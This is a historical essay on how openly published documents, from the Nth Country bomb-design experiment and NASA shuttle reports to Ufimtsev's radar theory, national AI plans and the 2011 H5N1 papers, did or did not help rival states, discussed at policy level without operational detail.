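The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment between 1964 and 1967, asking a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without using any secret information. Analysts used "Nth country" to mean whichever state would get the bomb next.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn, both with recent doctorates, began in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to produce a credible design with enough explosive force to matter militarily. They could use the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified material and could communicate with their supervisors only in writing. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the supervisors didn't want to give away answers with a raised eyebrow.

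The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three years and about three person-years of effort. This was partly because the physicists chose a plutonium design of the Nagasaki type over the simpler uranium design used at Hiroshima, which they said they could have finished much sooner. They thought the plutonium design had more potential and found it a more appealing problem. Two reviewers remarked that this was a natural choice for a scientist, but that a government might care more about quick results.

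Dobson and Selden finished their draft in December 1966 and submitted the design to a hypothetical test in April 1967. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited their report, eventually told them that the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

The physicists said they had two advantages over wartime Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they had a large literature on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics published since 1945, the year of the Smyth Report. The US Energy Department still withholds their bibliography, although every item in it was public. The bibliography would save a new team much of the work of finding the useful documents among thousands of useless ones.

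Three physicists with a library could therefore do the design work, though Frank put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Nobody built the device, so the verdict rests on expert judgement. The experiment also left out most of what a weapon requires. An appendix to the report estimated about $60 million for plants to make the plutonium, plus $10 million a year and several hundred staff to run them. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists many other needs, from specialists in materials and electronics to institutions able to manage a large construction project.

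### When a document is enough

Zippe's report was potentially more useful than a bomb design because it dealt with producing fissile material. Its usefulness depended first on how good a machine the reader needed. A company that sells reactor fuel needs an efficient centrifuge to compete on price, but a government that wants a few bombs can put up with a crude one, which is why the British were sceptical in 1960. An AEC task force reached a similar view around 1967. It supported continued secrecy for the latest technology, but could not rule out "significant progress" from unclassified information. Kemp likewise accepts that controls still hold back high-performance machines.

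The reader also needs parts. The document may be enough if local workshops can make them. Otherwise the programme has to buy abroad, as Pakistan did, which exposes it to export controls and foreign intelligence services. Jenkins points out that controls can slow even a capable state, which must then develop the technology at home and spend time finding out why its machines fail. Trained engineers matter most during this troubleshooting, because a report on a working machine gives much less help in fixing a faulty one.

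Wood and colleagues recount how Libya got centrifuge technology from Pakistan, which was far more than a report. Libya still never built a bomb, which Kemp blames on its political and bureaucratic institutions.

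## NASA's shuttle documents and a Soviet paper on radar reflection

Unlike a centrifuge programme, which could begin with two engineers and a published report, a space shuttle took thousands of people, new engines and a launch site. Documents could replace only part of that work, but the Soviet Union still collected NASA's shuttle documents for years before its own orbiter, Buran, flew in November 1988. Meanwhile, American engineers were using a book published in Moscow in 1962 to design aircraft that radar could barely detect.

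### Why Moscow wanted a shuttle

President Nixon approved the American shuttle in early 1972, and NASA defended it as a cheaper way to reach orbit. Soviet analysts did not believe this. The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* recounts that two mathematicians in Moscow, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, concluded that the shuttle would cost more than ordinary rockets and that the talk of savings must therefore be a cover for a military purpose. They suggested that it could take off from California, dive over Moscow on its first orbit, drop a nuclear bomb and fly home. They were right about the cost, but NASA believed its own figures and was not using them to hide a military purpose.

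The Party and government approved Buran on 17 February 1976, nine days before the date on the first version of this study. The study therefore cannot have led to the decision, although several veterans of the Soviet space programme said it did. Other Soviet institutes, however, had been studying the shuttle since soon after Nixon approved it, and at least one had also concluded that the savings were a cover story. The February decree ordered a system to counter the "likely adversary" in space. It had to carry 30 tons up and 20 tons down, close to the American shuttle's capacity.

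NASA's publications therefore had an effect before any engineer used them, because the specifications gave the Soviet military a capability to match. A government that publishes a plan can't choose which parts a suspicious rival will believe. NASA's published reasons might have reassured the Soviet military, but Soviet readers dismissed them as propaganda.

### How the collection worked

The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, its Russian initials) ran the collection of Western technology. Design bureaus asked for particular documents or equipment. The VPK compiled their requests into lists, gave each item a priority and a budget, and sent the lists to the KGB, military intelligence, trade officials and the Academy of Sciences. Each year the industrial ministries reported what the material had saved them.

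Most of this is known from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which reports that the Soviet Union acquired about 100,000 documents a year, roughly 90% of them unclassified. Soviet projects used about a fifth of the documents acquired. NASA documents and contractor studies were the most important unclassified source on aerospace, and they covered the shuttle's airframe, materials, flight computers and engines.

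Some of what the VPK wanted was evidently harder to get. It set aside over 50,000 roubles, roughly $140,000 in 1980 purchasing power, for documents on the orbiter's control system, and it is unlikely to have budgeted that much for reports it could order by post. The KGB also obtained documents on the shuttle's heat shielding, though it is unclear from the Pentagon's account whether those were secret.

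According to a secret estimate issued by the US Director of Central Intelligence in November 1984, the Soviets already had extensive data on the shuttle by 1971, but their institute responsible for aircraft engines took little interest in it. In 1973 the same institute was translating hundreds of English-language documents on the orbiter. The analysts inferred that Moscow decided to copy the shuttle, with some modifications, in 1973 or 1974. The Soviets had held the material for two years before they had a reason to use it.

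### Did the documents save years?

According to the 1985 report, the NASA material saved Soviet industry millions of roubles and "years of scientific research and testing time". The report is unsigned, but the CIA seems to have written it. Gates, as the agency's deputy director for intelligence, sent out a copy and remarked that the recipient might find the style familiar (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

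The people behind the claim had an interest in it. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger presented the report to the press during a wider American debate about restricting research, and said that "we are subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union" (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The figures for roubles saved came from Soviet ministries, whose managers also had reasons to make the savings look large. The American analysts admitted that the figures might be biased but thought them conservative on balance.

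Other passages in the same report weaken the claim. The analysts wrote that Western technology gave the Soviets more sophisticated weapons, but that the basic time needed to field them stayed about the same. Of the roughly 5,000 military projects that benefited each year in the early 1980s, about two thirds gained a higher technical level, and 27% skipped or shortened a stage of research. The analysts were also more specific when they had better evidence. For a fighter radar based on documents about the American F-18, they gave a saving of five years and listed the methods that Soviet engineers had copied, while for the shuttle they gave the saving only as "years".

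Buran's schedule also doesn't suggest that the documents saved much time. The American shuttle took a little over nine years from Nixon's approval to its first flight in April 1981. Buran took almost thirteen from the decree to its first and only flight, even though its designers had the documents and could watch the American shuttle fly while they worked. The documents may still have saved some time, since Buran might have taken fifteen years without them.

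Chladek, in *A Brief History of the Soviet Space Shuttle Buran, Part One*, describes how much the American and Soviet shuttles differed despite their similar shape. The American orbiter carried its main engines in its tail. Buran had no main engines because its designers put them on the rocket, which could then also launch other payloads.

| Part | What American sources could supply | What Soviet engineers did |
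|---|---|---|
| Outer shape | A shape that NASA had already tested at length in wind tunnels | Took about five years to settle a similar one, in 1980, with a different balance |
| Main engines | Reports on propulsion | Developed their own hydrogen engines, ready for flight in 1987 |
| Boosters | A design using solid fuel | Used liquid fuel instead |
| Heat shield | Documents obtained by the KGB; flight data released in 1982 | Refined and fitted their own tiles, one of the two slowest jobs |

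The similar outline is weak evidence of copying. Both orbiters had to survive the same re-entry conditions, and both needed wings that would let them land far to the side of their orbital path. But NASA had spent hundreds of hours in wind tunnels to find a shape that worked, and the Soviets could see that shape in photographs. This probably spared them some unworkable designs, even without the technical reports.

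Soviet engineers could use reports on propulsion to set targets for a hydrogen engine, but they still had to build and test engines and learn to handle the fuel. Liquid hydrogen is powerful, but it boils at about 20 degrees above absolute zero and leaks through very small gaps. Soviet rocket engineers had long preferred other fuels, and American analysts wrote in 1984 that Soviet work on hydrogen engines had lagged.

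If NASA's documents saved the Soviets work, it was most likely on the heat shield. In June 1982 NASA released measurements of surface heating from the shuttle's second and third flights, and estimated that the data could save the Soviets the equivalent of $750 million in research and development. NASA had published the data itself, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the loss. The release came too late to affect Buran's shape but in time for work on the tiles, which was going slowly. The rocket first flew in 1987, a year before the orbiter, so the orbiter was probably what held up Buran's flight in the end. Time saved on its tiles could have brought the flight forward.

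The dollar figure is still a poor guide to how much time the data saved. It estimates what the data might have cost to produce, and a country without the data can make up for it by spending more. When the orbiter, rocket and launch site fell behind schedule in the mid-1980s, the Soviet government put in more money and many times more workers. Without NASA's data, it might have spent even more and flown in the same year.

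Timing also limited what the collectors could achieve. Soviet designers usually fixed the technology of a new system when development began and kept later ideas for the next version, so a report that came out just before that point could be far more useful than the same report two years later. According to the second part of the 1984 estimate from the Director of Central Intelligence, critical Western technology typically took five to ten years to appear in a Soviet weapon, though recent cases had taken two or three. The analysts therefore concluded that delay and uncertainty in the flow of data might force the Soviets to put in more of their own effort, accept a less capable system or finish late.

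According to the estimate, material the Soviets obtained secretly had a more direct effect, item for item, on their military programmes, but open sources contributed more to the space effort overall because there were far more of them. The analysts named Buran among the programmes that had used open material directly, but they could not determine how much of its benefit came from open sources and how much from secret ones. KGB collection may therefore account for some of the "years" in the 1985 claim.

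### The story of the planted designs

Americans knew so much about the VPK's collection partly because of Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated stolen Western technology. In 1981 he began passing about 4,000 secret documents to French intelligence, which called him "Farewell". France shared them with the United States. The documents included lists of what Soviet collectors had obtained and what they still wanted.

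Weiss later claimed in *The Farewell Dossier* that the Americans used those lists to plant faulty technology. He wrote that in January 1982, as an official on the National Security Council staff, he proposed supplying the collectors with products that would look genuine and later fail. He said that the CIA carried out the plan, and that altered computer chips, flawed turbines and misleading information about stealth aircraft reached the Soviets. Right after these examples, he claimed in a single sentence that the Soviet shuttle was "a rejected NASA design".

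He offered no drawing, date or document to support his claim about the shuttle. If he meant that the deception gave Buran its design, it came too late. The decree came six years before his proposal, and the designers had settled the shape two years before his proposal. American agents could have planted a bad component later, but Buran's flight succeeded. NASA and its contractors also studied many shuttle designs that they never built, and Soviet collectors could have picked up some of those without any deception.

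In a more famous allegation, Thomas Reed, a former Reagan official, attributed the 1982 explosion of a Siberian gas pipeline to circuits that the CIA had sabotaged. The Space Review's *Theft, the sincerest form of flattery* repeats the story but calls it far-fetched.

Weiss thought his scheme would succeed even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had collected. NASA's open reports were easier to trust because NASA was using them to build and fly its own shuttle, which false figures would have endangered.

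### A poor thing to copy

The documents may have saved the Soviet programme a couple of years, but the resulting orbiter, Buran, flew only once, without a crew. The Space Review argues that Buran was too expensive to operate and had no effective mission, and that the loss of NASA's technology probably worked in America's favour. Cheaper development made it easier for Moscow to commit to an orbiter it couldn't afford to run.

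This verdict on Buran is fair, though it relies partly on hindsight. Soviet leaders approved the project as insurance against a military threat, and insurance isn't expected to pay for itself. The money also bought a new rocket that could carry other heavy payloads. But the threat wasn't real. Soviet analysts had already worked out that the shuttle made no economic sense, which was a good reason not to build one, but they took it as proof that the shuttle had a hidden purpose.

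Soviet engineers could learn a great deal from NASA's documents about how to build a shuttle, but very little about whether their country needed one. Buran was a bad investment because the shuttle was a disappointing one. This should give publishers little reassurance, because a rival who copies a good idea benefits from it.

### What Ufimtsev calculated

In 1962 a Soviet publisher openly released *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, a short book by Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Moscow radio-engineering institute. It described how radio waves scatter from metal objects with sharp edges, but contained no plan for an aircraft. Accounts of the case usually say that the Soviet authorities allowed publication because they saw no military value in the book.

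Radar sends out radio waves and detects the part that an object reflects back. The returning signal weakens with the fourth power of the distance, so halving the range at which a radar can detect an aircraft requires cutting the aircraft's reflection to a sixteenth. Cutting the range to a tenth requires cutting the reflection to one ten-thousandth. A designer who wants to hide an aircraft therefore needs a way to predict very faint reflections before the aircraft is built.

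Engineers usually estimated a radar echo by treating each flat piece of metal as part of an endless sheet. A radio wave striking such a sheet creates an electric current of known strength, which produces the reflected wave. This method works well when a plate faces the radar, because the reflection is then strong and mirror-like. If the designer tilts the plate so that the main reflection goes in another direction, most of the remaining echo may come from the edges, where the endless-sheet assumption is wrong.

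Ufimtsev split the current into two parts:

J = J₀ + J₁

J₀ is the current that would flow if the surface went on forever. J₁ is the correction, concentrated near the edges. He found it by starting from the exact solution for a wave striking a wedge, treating each edge of the object as a small piece of such a wedge, and working out what that piece would add to the echo. An engineer could then add the contributions of all the plates and edges to get the whole object's echo from a given direction.

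### From Moscow to the F-117

The Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, the US Air Force's organisation for reading Soviet science, published an English translation of the book in 1971, nine years after the original. Four years later, the translation helped to produce an aircraft.

In the October 1973 war, Soviet-made missiles and guns shot down large numbers of Israeli aircraft. This made air defenses an urgent problem for the Americans, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked aircraft companies whether they could build a plane that radar could barely detect. Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed, was working on that question when he came across Ufimtsev's method.

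Overholser combined it with a suggestion from Bill Schroeder, a Lockheed mathematician, to build the whole aircraft out of flat panels. Computers of the time could not accurately calculate the radar echo of a smoothly curved aircraft, but they could handle a limited number of flat panels and straight edges. Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division responsible, recalled in his memoir that the first version of the program took about five weeks to write. Engineers could now calculate how changing a panel's angle would affect the echo, without building and measuring a new model each time.

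This led to Have Blue, a small test aircraft that first flew in December 1977, and then to the F-117, a strike aircraft that entered service in 1983. Their odd faceted shapes come partly from the limits of the calculation. They also flew badly, and a pilot could control them only with the help of onboard computers, which Ufimtsev's book did not cover.

Writers have often repeated Rich's account, which gave Ufimtsev enormous credit, and some have exaggerated it by saying that a Soviet scientist invented stealth. The flat panels, the program and the flight controls were American. Northrop lost the competition to Lockheed even though it also knew the theory, which one of its engineers, Kenneth Mitzner, had extended for the Air Force in 1974.

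The American mathematician Joseph Keller's own theory of edge diffraction, published in 1962, could also have partly replaced the book. The original version gave infinite answers in some important directions, which made it awkward for calculating radar reflections, but engineers were already fixing it in the 1970s. Lockheed could also have relied more on measuring physical models. The book therefore probably saved Overholser months of work, perhaps more, and may have helped Lockheed meet the competition's deadline. The United States would very likely have developed stealth aircraft without it.

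### Why the Soviet Union did not get there first

Soviet designers could read the book in Russian as soon as it was published, and they could have telephoned its author, Ufimtsev. According to Rich, Ufimtsev said years later that senior Soviet designers had shown no interest in his theories. This account is second-hand, and Rich, an American, may have embellished it, but it fits what else is known.

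The Soviet Union could probably have found the computer time to design a stealth aircraft if its leaders had wanted one badly enough. Weak computers are the usual explanation for why it did not build one. The method requires thousands of repeated calculations, so it is of little use without a capable computer, and American intelligence analysts estimated in 1984 that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in computing. But the same analysts thought the lag had not seriously delayed Soviet military systems in general.

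The way the Soviet system chose projects may have mattered more. Officials compared a major project with the best Western technology before approving it, according to the Pentagon's 1985 report. American analysts noted that documents showing a successful Western demonstration helped Soviet engineers get new ideas past the bureaucracy. Engineers who wanted to build a shuttle could cite NASA's work, but in the 1960s there was no American aircraft based on Ufimtsev's equations to cite, and the later American programme was secret. A state that is good at copying foreign technology may therefore overlook an idea published at home.

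A country's absorptive capacity depends on more than how advanced its scientists are. Ufimtsev understood his own theory better than anyone at Lockheed, but Overholser had a problem that someone would pay to solve, a computer to work on it, colleagues who could turn the answer into an aircraft, and a translation the Air Force had paid for before anyone at Lockheed needed it. The Soviet engine institute gained a similar advantage in 1973, when the shuttle documents it had neglected became relevant to a project the state wanted.

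## National research plans that rival governments read

At a Tokyo conference in October 1981, Japan presented foreign researchers with a plan for a new kind of computer, the "fifth generation". NASA's documents had described a shuttle that American engineers were already building, but this was a research plan in the strict sense, written before anyone knew whether the work would succeed. Within two years, Britain, the European Community and the United States were all setting up their own large computing programmes.

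A plan like this can provoke a rival government into starting or enlarging a programme. It can also instruct the rival's engineers, if they do something differently because of what they read. Japan's plan clearly provoked other governments. Whether it also instructed their engineers depends on how much of the plan their programmes used.

### What Japan proposed

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the project in 1982 and set up an institute, ICOT, to run it with Japanese computer companies. The plan relied on logic programming, in which people write facts and rules instead of the step-by-step instructions of ordinary programming, and the machine answers questions by proving the answers from them. Given the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the machine can prove that Anna is Carla's grandmother.

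Many of these steps don't depend on each other, so the planners expected a machine with many processors to carry them out at the same time. They wanted it to perform 100 million to a billion logical steps per second, when a typical workstation managed about 100,000. They allowed ten years: three for initial research, four for the parts of the system and three for a working prototype.

Japan wanted foreigners to read all this. Critics had accused it of living off other countries' research, and it promised to make the project's results available abroad. It also invited Britain to take part.

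Much of the plan's technical content had come from abroad. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* describes how the planners gathered information from the best people worldwide, agreed on a view of the future and distributed the result, especially to Japanese industry. Researchers in Marseille and Edinburgh had developed logic programming in the early 1970s, so European readers could already learn about it without the Japanese plan. The plan could still tell them that a rich country was prepared to invest in it.

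Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project did not succeed commercially. Between 1982 and 1992 it received ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). It produced five parallel machines and software for tasks such as legal reasoning and proving theorems. But ordinary processors improved so quickly that cheaper, general-purpose workstations overtook the project's specialized machines.

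The software also had a basic problem. To run logic programs in parallel, the engineers used languages that commit to one applicable rule and discard the alternatives. This made the programs easier to run on many processors, but the machine could miss answers that followed from its own facts, and the project lost much of what had made logic programming attractive. A rival that faithfully copied the design in 1982 would probably have had the same problem.

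### Britain and Europe borrow the organisation

The British government sent academics, officials and business people to the Tokyo conference. They concluded that imitating the Japanese approach at home would be better than joining the project. In July 1982 a minister told Parliament that Britain supported the relevant subjects "in a rather fragmentary way" and that he had appointed a committee to advise him (Hansard, 1982). John Alvey of British Telecom chaired the committee. The abstract of his paper, *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (Alvey, 1983), says that the government set up the committee in response to the Japanese programme.

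In April 1983 the British government announced what became the Alvey Programme, a five-year research effort costing £350 million, about £200 million of it public money. Hansard (1983) lists four areas: software engineering, very densely packed chips, communication between people and machines, and knowledge-based systems. The last overlapped most with the Japanese goal. The announcement did not commit Britain to logic programming or to building a parallel machine for it.

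Lord Trefgarne read the House of Lords the prepared statement, which referred to "overseas competition" without naming Japan. He was more direct in the discussion afterwards. When a member asked how much Japan was spending, he had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report, but he was sure the sum was "fairly substantial". He later said that Japan was making a major national effort and that Britain had to respond, which individual companies could not be expected to do alone. The comparison with Japan could evidently help justify the programme even though the minister knew little about the Japanese budget.

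The Alvey Programme brought in little new money, at least at first. Three departments were to find the £200 million from their existing allocations for the government's planning period. The committee had wanted about £234 million and had recommended that the government pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects, but ministers offered 50% for all of them. From 1988 the programme shrank, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alvey Programme*.

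Britain also had its own reasons. The computer industry had asked for the committee, and the government already thought its support for the field was scattered. Treleaven recalls that before the Tokyo conference, European companies and universities had little contact within their own countries and almost none across borders. Japan's plan probably made governments deal with these problems sooner, but it didn't cause them.

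The European Community had the same problems on a larger scale. The main phase of its programme, ESPRIT, began in 1984 with a budget of about 1.5 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) over five years, split equally between the Community and the participants. Treleaven says that government delegations came home from Tokyo having concluded that Japan organised industrial research better and might come to lead the world in computer products. Both ESPRIT and Alvey, he says, followed from these conclusions. Joint research between companies and universities, at a stage before anyone had a product to sell, became the standard way European governments funded the field. His university, University College London, ended up working more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company.

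Treleaven was not neutral, since he wrote this for the Japanese project's own final evaluation, had briefly worked at ICOT and was advising the European Commission. But the British announcement supports his main point by calling collaboration the key feature of the programme. So Europeans did learn from the Japanese, but mostly about managing research rather than building a computer. A visiting official could learn this in a few days. A manager could use it whether or not logic programming worked, so it was safer to copy than an untested machine.

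### DARPA and the choice of rival

The American programme was the most ambitious. DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983, set out a plan to spend about $600 million in the first five years. Three military applications were to drive the research: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage a naval battle. The summary and opening chapters justify the programme by military needs and recent advances in AI and chips, and don't mention Japan. An appendix says DARPA had reviewed related programmes at home and abroad, but only people with security clearance could see the list.

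Japan had been more prominent in private. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, describes how the agency's director, Robert Cooper, promoted the programme by connecting it to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japanese competition. A draft from May 1983 replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the foreign threat but still called the programme "a fifth generation activity". Officials could exchange one rival for another, which suggests they were using the rival mainly to persuade people.

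The May draft shows some signs of Japanese technical influence. It proposed simulating a "data flow" computer, which carries out each operation as soon as the necessary data arrive. Americans had developed the idea without exploiting it, and the Japanese had recently taken it up. The draft also aimed to raise the speed of logic machines from 10,000 inferences per second to 100 million by 1990, and 100 million was the bottom of Japan's target range. But these were two of eleven areas of computer architecture in the draft, and the schedules in the October plan provided for buying Lisp machines, computers built for the language that most American AI researchers used. DARPA seems to have treated the Japanese approach as one possibility among many.

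Roland and Shiman give several other reasons for the programme. DARPA had been funding research on how people and computers could work together since 1962, and better chips seemed to make much more powerful machines possible. The Falklands War in 1982 had shown how vulnerable a major military power could be to "smart" weapons. Cooper and Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, also each wanted a big programme for his own reasons. Japan helped them get it, but DARPA would probably have pursued the field even without the Tokyo conference.

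Cooper and Kahn disagreed about what the plan should promise. Kahn thought researchers at the edge of knowledge could not predict which applications would follow, or when. He compared the work to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who would have had no need to go if they had already known what they would find. Cooper needed military uses and dates he could take to Congress. The May draft contained both a diagram of Kahn's broad research base and a timeline in Cooper's style, and Roland and Shiman consider the two incompatible.

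A foreign analyst who studied DARPA's timelines might have mistaken them for the engineers' best forecast, when some of the dates were included because Congress wanted dates. A plan has to win funding as well as guide research, and outsiders can't easily tell which sentences serve which purpose.

DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project, but did not achieve the machine intelligence it had promised. Its managers kept the parts that had succeeded technically and turned to high-performance computing. Since Japan did not reach its goal either, nobody can say how much sooner a rival could have reached that goal by reading the Japanese plan. The plan did lead rivals to fund some research and start some collaborations earlier.

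### The American and Chinese AI plans

In October 2016 the US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal research, published a strategic plan for AI. The plan listed seven priorities, including long-term research, safety, shared data and a larger supply of researchers, but contained no instructions for building any particular system. In July 2017 China's State Council issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with intermediate targets for 2020 and 2025.

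The Chinese plan shows that its drafters knew about foreign plans and saw them as a reason to hurry, much as British ministers had used Japan. Early on, it says that the major developed countries were rushing to issue AI plans and policies in order to take the lead, and the United States was an obvious example. But the passage names no American document, so it doesn't show that the Chinese plan was a response to the American one. The two plans also share topics, such as cooperation between people and machines, ethics, technical standards and training, but two governments that ask their experts what AI research needs are likely to get similar lists.

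The order of events favours other explanations, because China had a national AI policy before there was an American plan to copy. The State Council included AI in its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a board game that originated in China. Two months later, Chinese ministries issued a three-year plan for AI, five months before the Americans published theirs.

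AlphaGo's effect is harder to separate from that of existing policy. The match showed what AI could do in a way any official could understand without reading a technical document, and it probably did more than a list of research priorities to convince Chinese leaders that AI mattered. But ministries rarely write a three-year plan in two months, so some work on the 2016 plan probably began before the match. AlphaGo's victory over the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 came too late to shape much of the July plan.

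The American plan may still have helped Chinese officials argue for a more ambitious policy in 2017. Confirming this would require dated drafts or minutes from the drafting group, which the Chinese government does not normally publish. Even if the plan did help, it only provoked a policy response, because it contained no method that a Chinese laboratory could have followed.

### OpenAI's date for an automated researcher

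Companies now publish such goals too. In October 2025 OpenAI said it was aiming for an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025). The Information called the prediction strikingly specific because it set the second goal for March 2028. The 2028 system would be able to set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026).

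OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it has reached the first goal, the intern. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It repeats the March 2028 date for the automated researcher.

The post reports results as well as a goal, some of which would interest a competitor. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, programs that write and run code with some independence. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. A foreign government could take this as evidence that a leading laboratory finds agents worth a lot of money. It couldn't learn from the post how OpenAI trained them, and the company says it will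 balance future disclosures against protecting security and proprietary information.

Much work also remains before 2028. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, but a system that sets its own research questions would have to do a lot of it.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in ChinaTalk that people often mistake ambitions for achievements. Many people in Washington believe that China is winning or catching up, although benchmarks consistently put its models behind American ones, and she thinks some of them are treating goals in Chinese policy documents as capabilities. She gives the example of data, which the Chinese government treats as a strategic national asset. The industry that prepares specialised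 data for the later stages of training is still very undeveloped, and Chinese laboratories still buy such data.

A Chinese official could make the same mistake about OpenAI by treating March 2028 as a delivery date. Qian worries that Americans who fear losing a race overreact to selective evidence and will always want a larger lead before they agree to slow down. A published date can add to that fear in either country, and could lead a government to fund a rival programme, as Japan's plan helped to do in the 1980s, even if the company never meets the date.

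## The 2011 bird flu papers and publication review in biology

OpenAI could announce a date for its automated researcher without explaining how it would build one, but biologists who want to publish in a leading journal normally have to describe their experiments well enough for others to repeat them. In 2011 two groups of virologists described experiments on H5N1, a bird flu virus, in that much detail, and the American government asked them to remove the methods.

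H5N1 bird flu rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic. Each group produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for people. The research was dual-use, because health officials could use it to prepare for a pandemic and someone else might use it to start one.

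### The request to remove the methods

Fouchier announced his first results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the American government, reviewed both manuscripts.

On 20 December, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both projects, announced the board's request. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) said the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The request was not binding. The government also said it was working on a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit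 details of two H5N1 studies* reported that board members and others involved called the request a first.

The board was therefore willing to disclose that the result was possible but withhold the detailed method. Like General Groves in 1945, it assumed that the details mattered more than the outline.

According to Zimmer (2011), in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, the virologist Vincent Racaniello objected that unknown scientists with a fresh view of a problem often do the best experiments. Nobody can put such people on a list of approved readers in advance. His objection had no immediate effect, and the researchers decided to cut the disputed passages.

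### Why the details came out

At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. They then revised the manuscripts, and the American board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections. According to Akst, in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*, the director of NIH and the health secretary agreed in April that both papers should appear in full.

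NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. One was that the risk looked smaller than it had in December, as the majority no longer thought the manuscripts would enable anyone to misuse the work in the near term. The reversal is weaker evidence against redaction than it first appears, because it partly reflected this lower estimate of the risk.

But three months after the government's announcement, there was also still no secure way to share the redacted details. The board blamed complex questions, many of them legal, and urged the government to resolve them quickly. Flu surveillance depends on laboratories and health ministries in many countries, including poor ones where the virus was spreading among birds. Somebody would have had to decide who could receive the details and what would happen to a recipient who passed them on. A short list of recipients would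 have left out people who needed the details, while a long one would probably have led to a leak. Without any list, the board could only recommend publishing the details to everyone or withholding them from nearly everyone.

People outside the two laboratories also knew about the work by then. Fouchier had described it to the audience in Malta, and the manuscripts had gone to two journals and a government board. Some of these people knew only the outline, and there is no sign that anyone leaked the rest. But redaction would have depended on everyone who had seen the full manuscripts keeping the details secret for as long as they mattered. The board also noted that both groups had used well-known techniques. Even a redacted paper would have shown other specialists that such experiments could succeed, which would have made the missing details less of an obstacle.

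New information about how H5N1 was evolving in the field persuaded the majority that the findings might help with surveillance and vaccine stockpile decisions.

The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect their populations. International flu surveillance relies on countries' willingness to share virus samples, and a government has less reason to keep sending them if it can't read what foreign scientists learned from such viruses. In 2011 WHO had negotiated a framework under which countries would share samples and also share in benefits such as vaccines. On 30 December 2011, ten days after the American request, WHO issued a statement of concern that the new research could undermine this framework (listed in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza*, 2013).

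### The six who disagreed

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper still contained enough information for someone to misuse it in the near term. They were less worried about Kawaoka's, which was based on less virulent strains.

The dissenters also doubted the benefits. The virus might evolve differently in nature than it had in the laboratory, so looking for the laboratory changes could distract surveillance teams from more important ones. The existing surveillance system was also poorly equipped to detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread, so health officials would probably not get the full benefit of the data soon. The dissenters agreed with the majority that the government needed a secure way to share sensitive findings.

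Their argument about surveillance was strong, and the majority admitted that more research was needed to confirm the benefits. It is harder to judge who was right about the danger, because the government had arranged for the board to receive a classified briefing and unpublished data. The lack of any known attack since then does not settle the question either. A catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year would be worth a lot of effort to prevent, but it most likely would not happen within 15 years.

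### An export licence for a manuscript

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government. Many Dutch officials wanted to block his paper but had no law that let them do so directly, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They instead used European export controls, which are meant to stop the spread of weapons technology, and told him he needed a licence to send his manuscript abroad. He refused at first but then applied, facing up to six years in prison if he published without a licence, and the government granted it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

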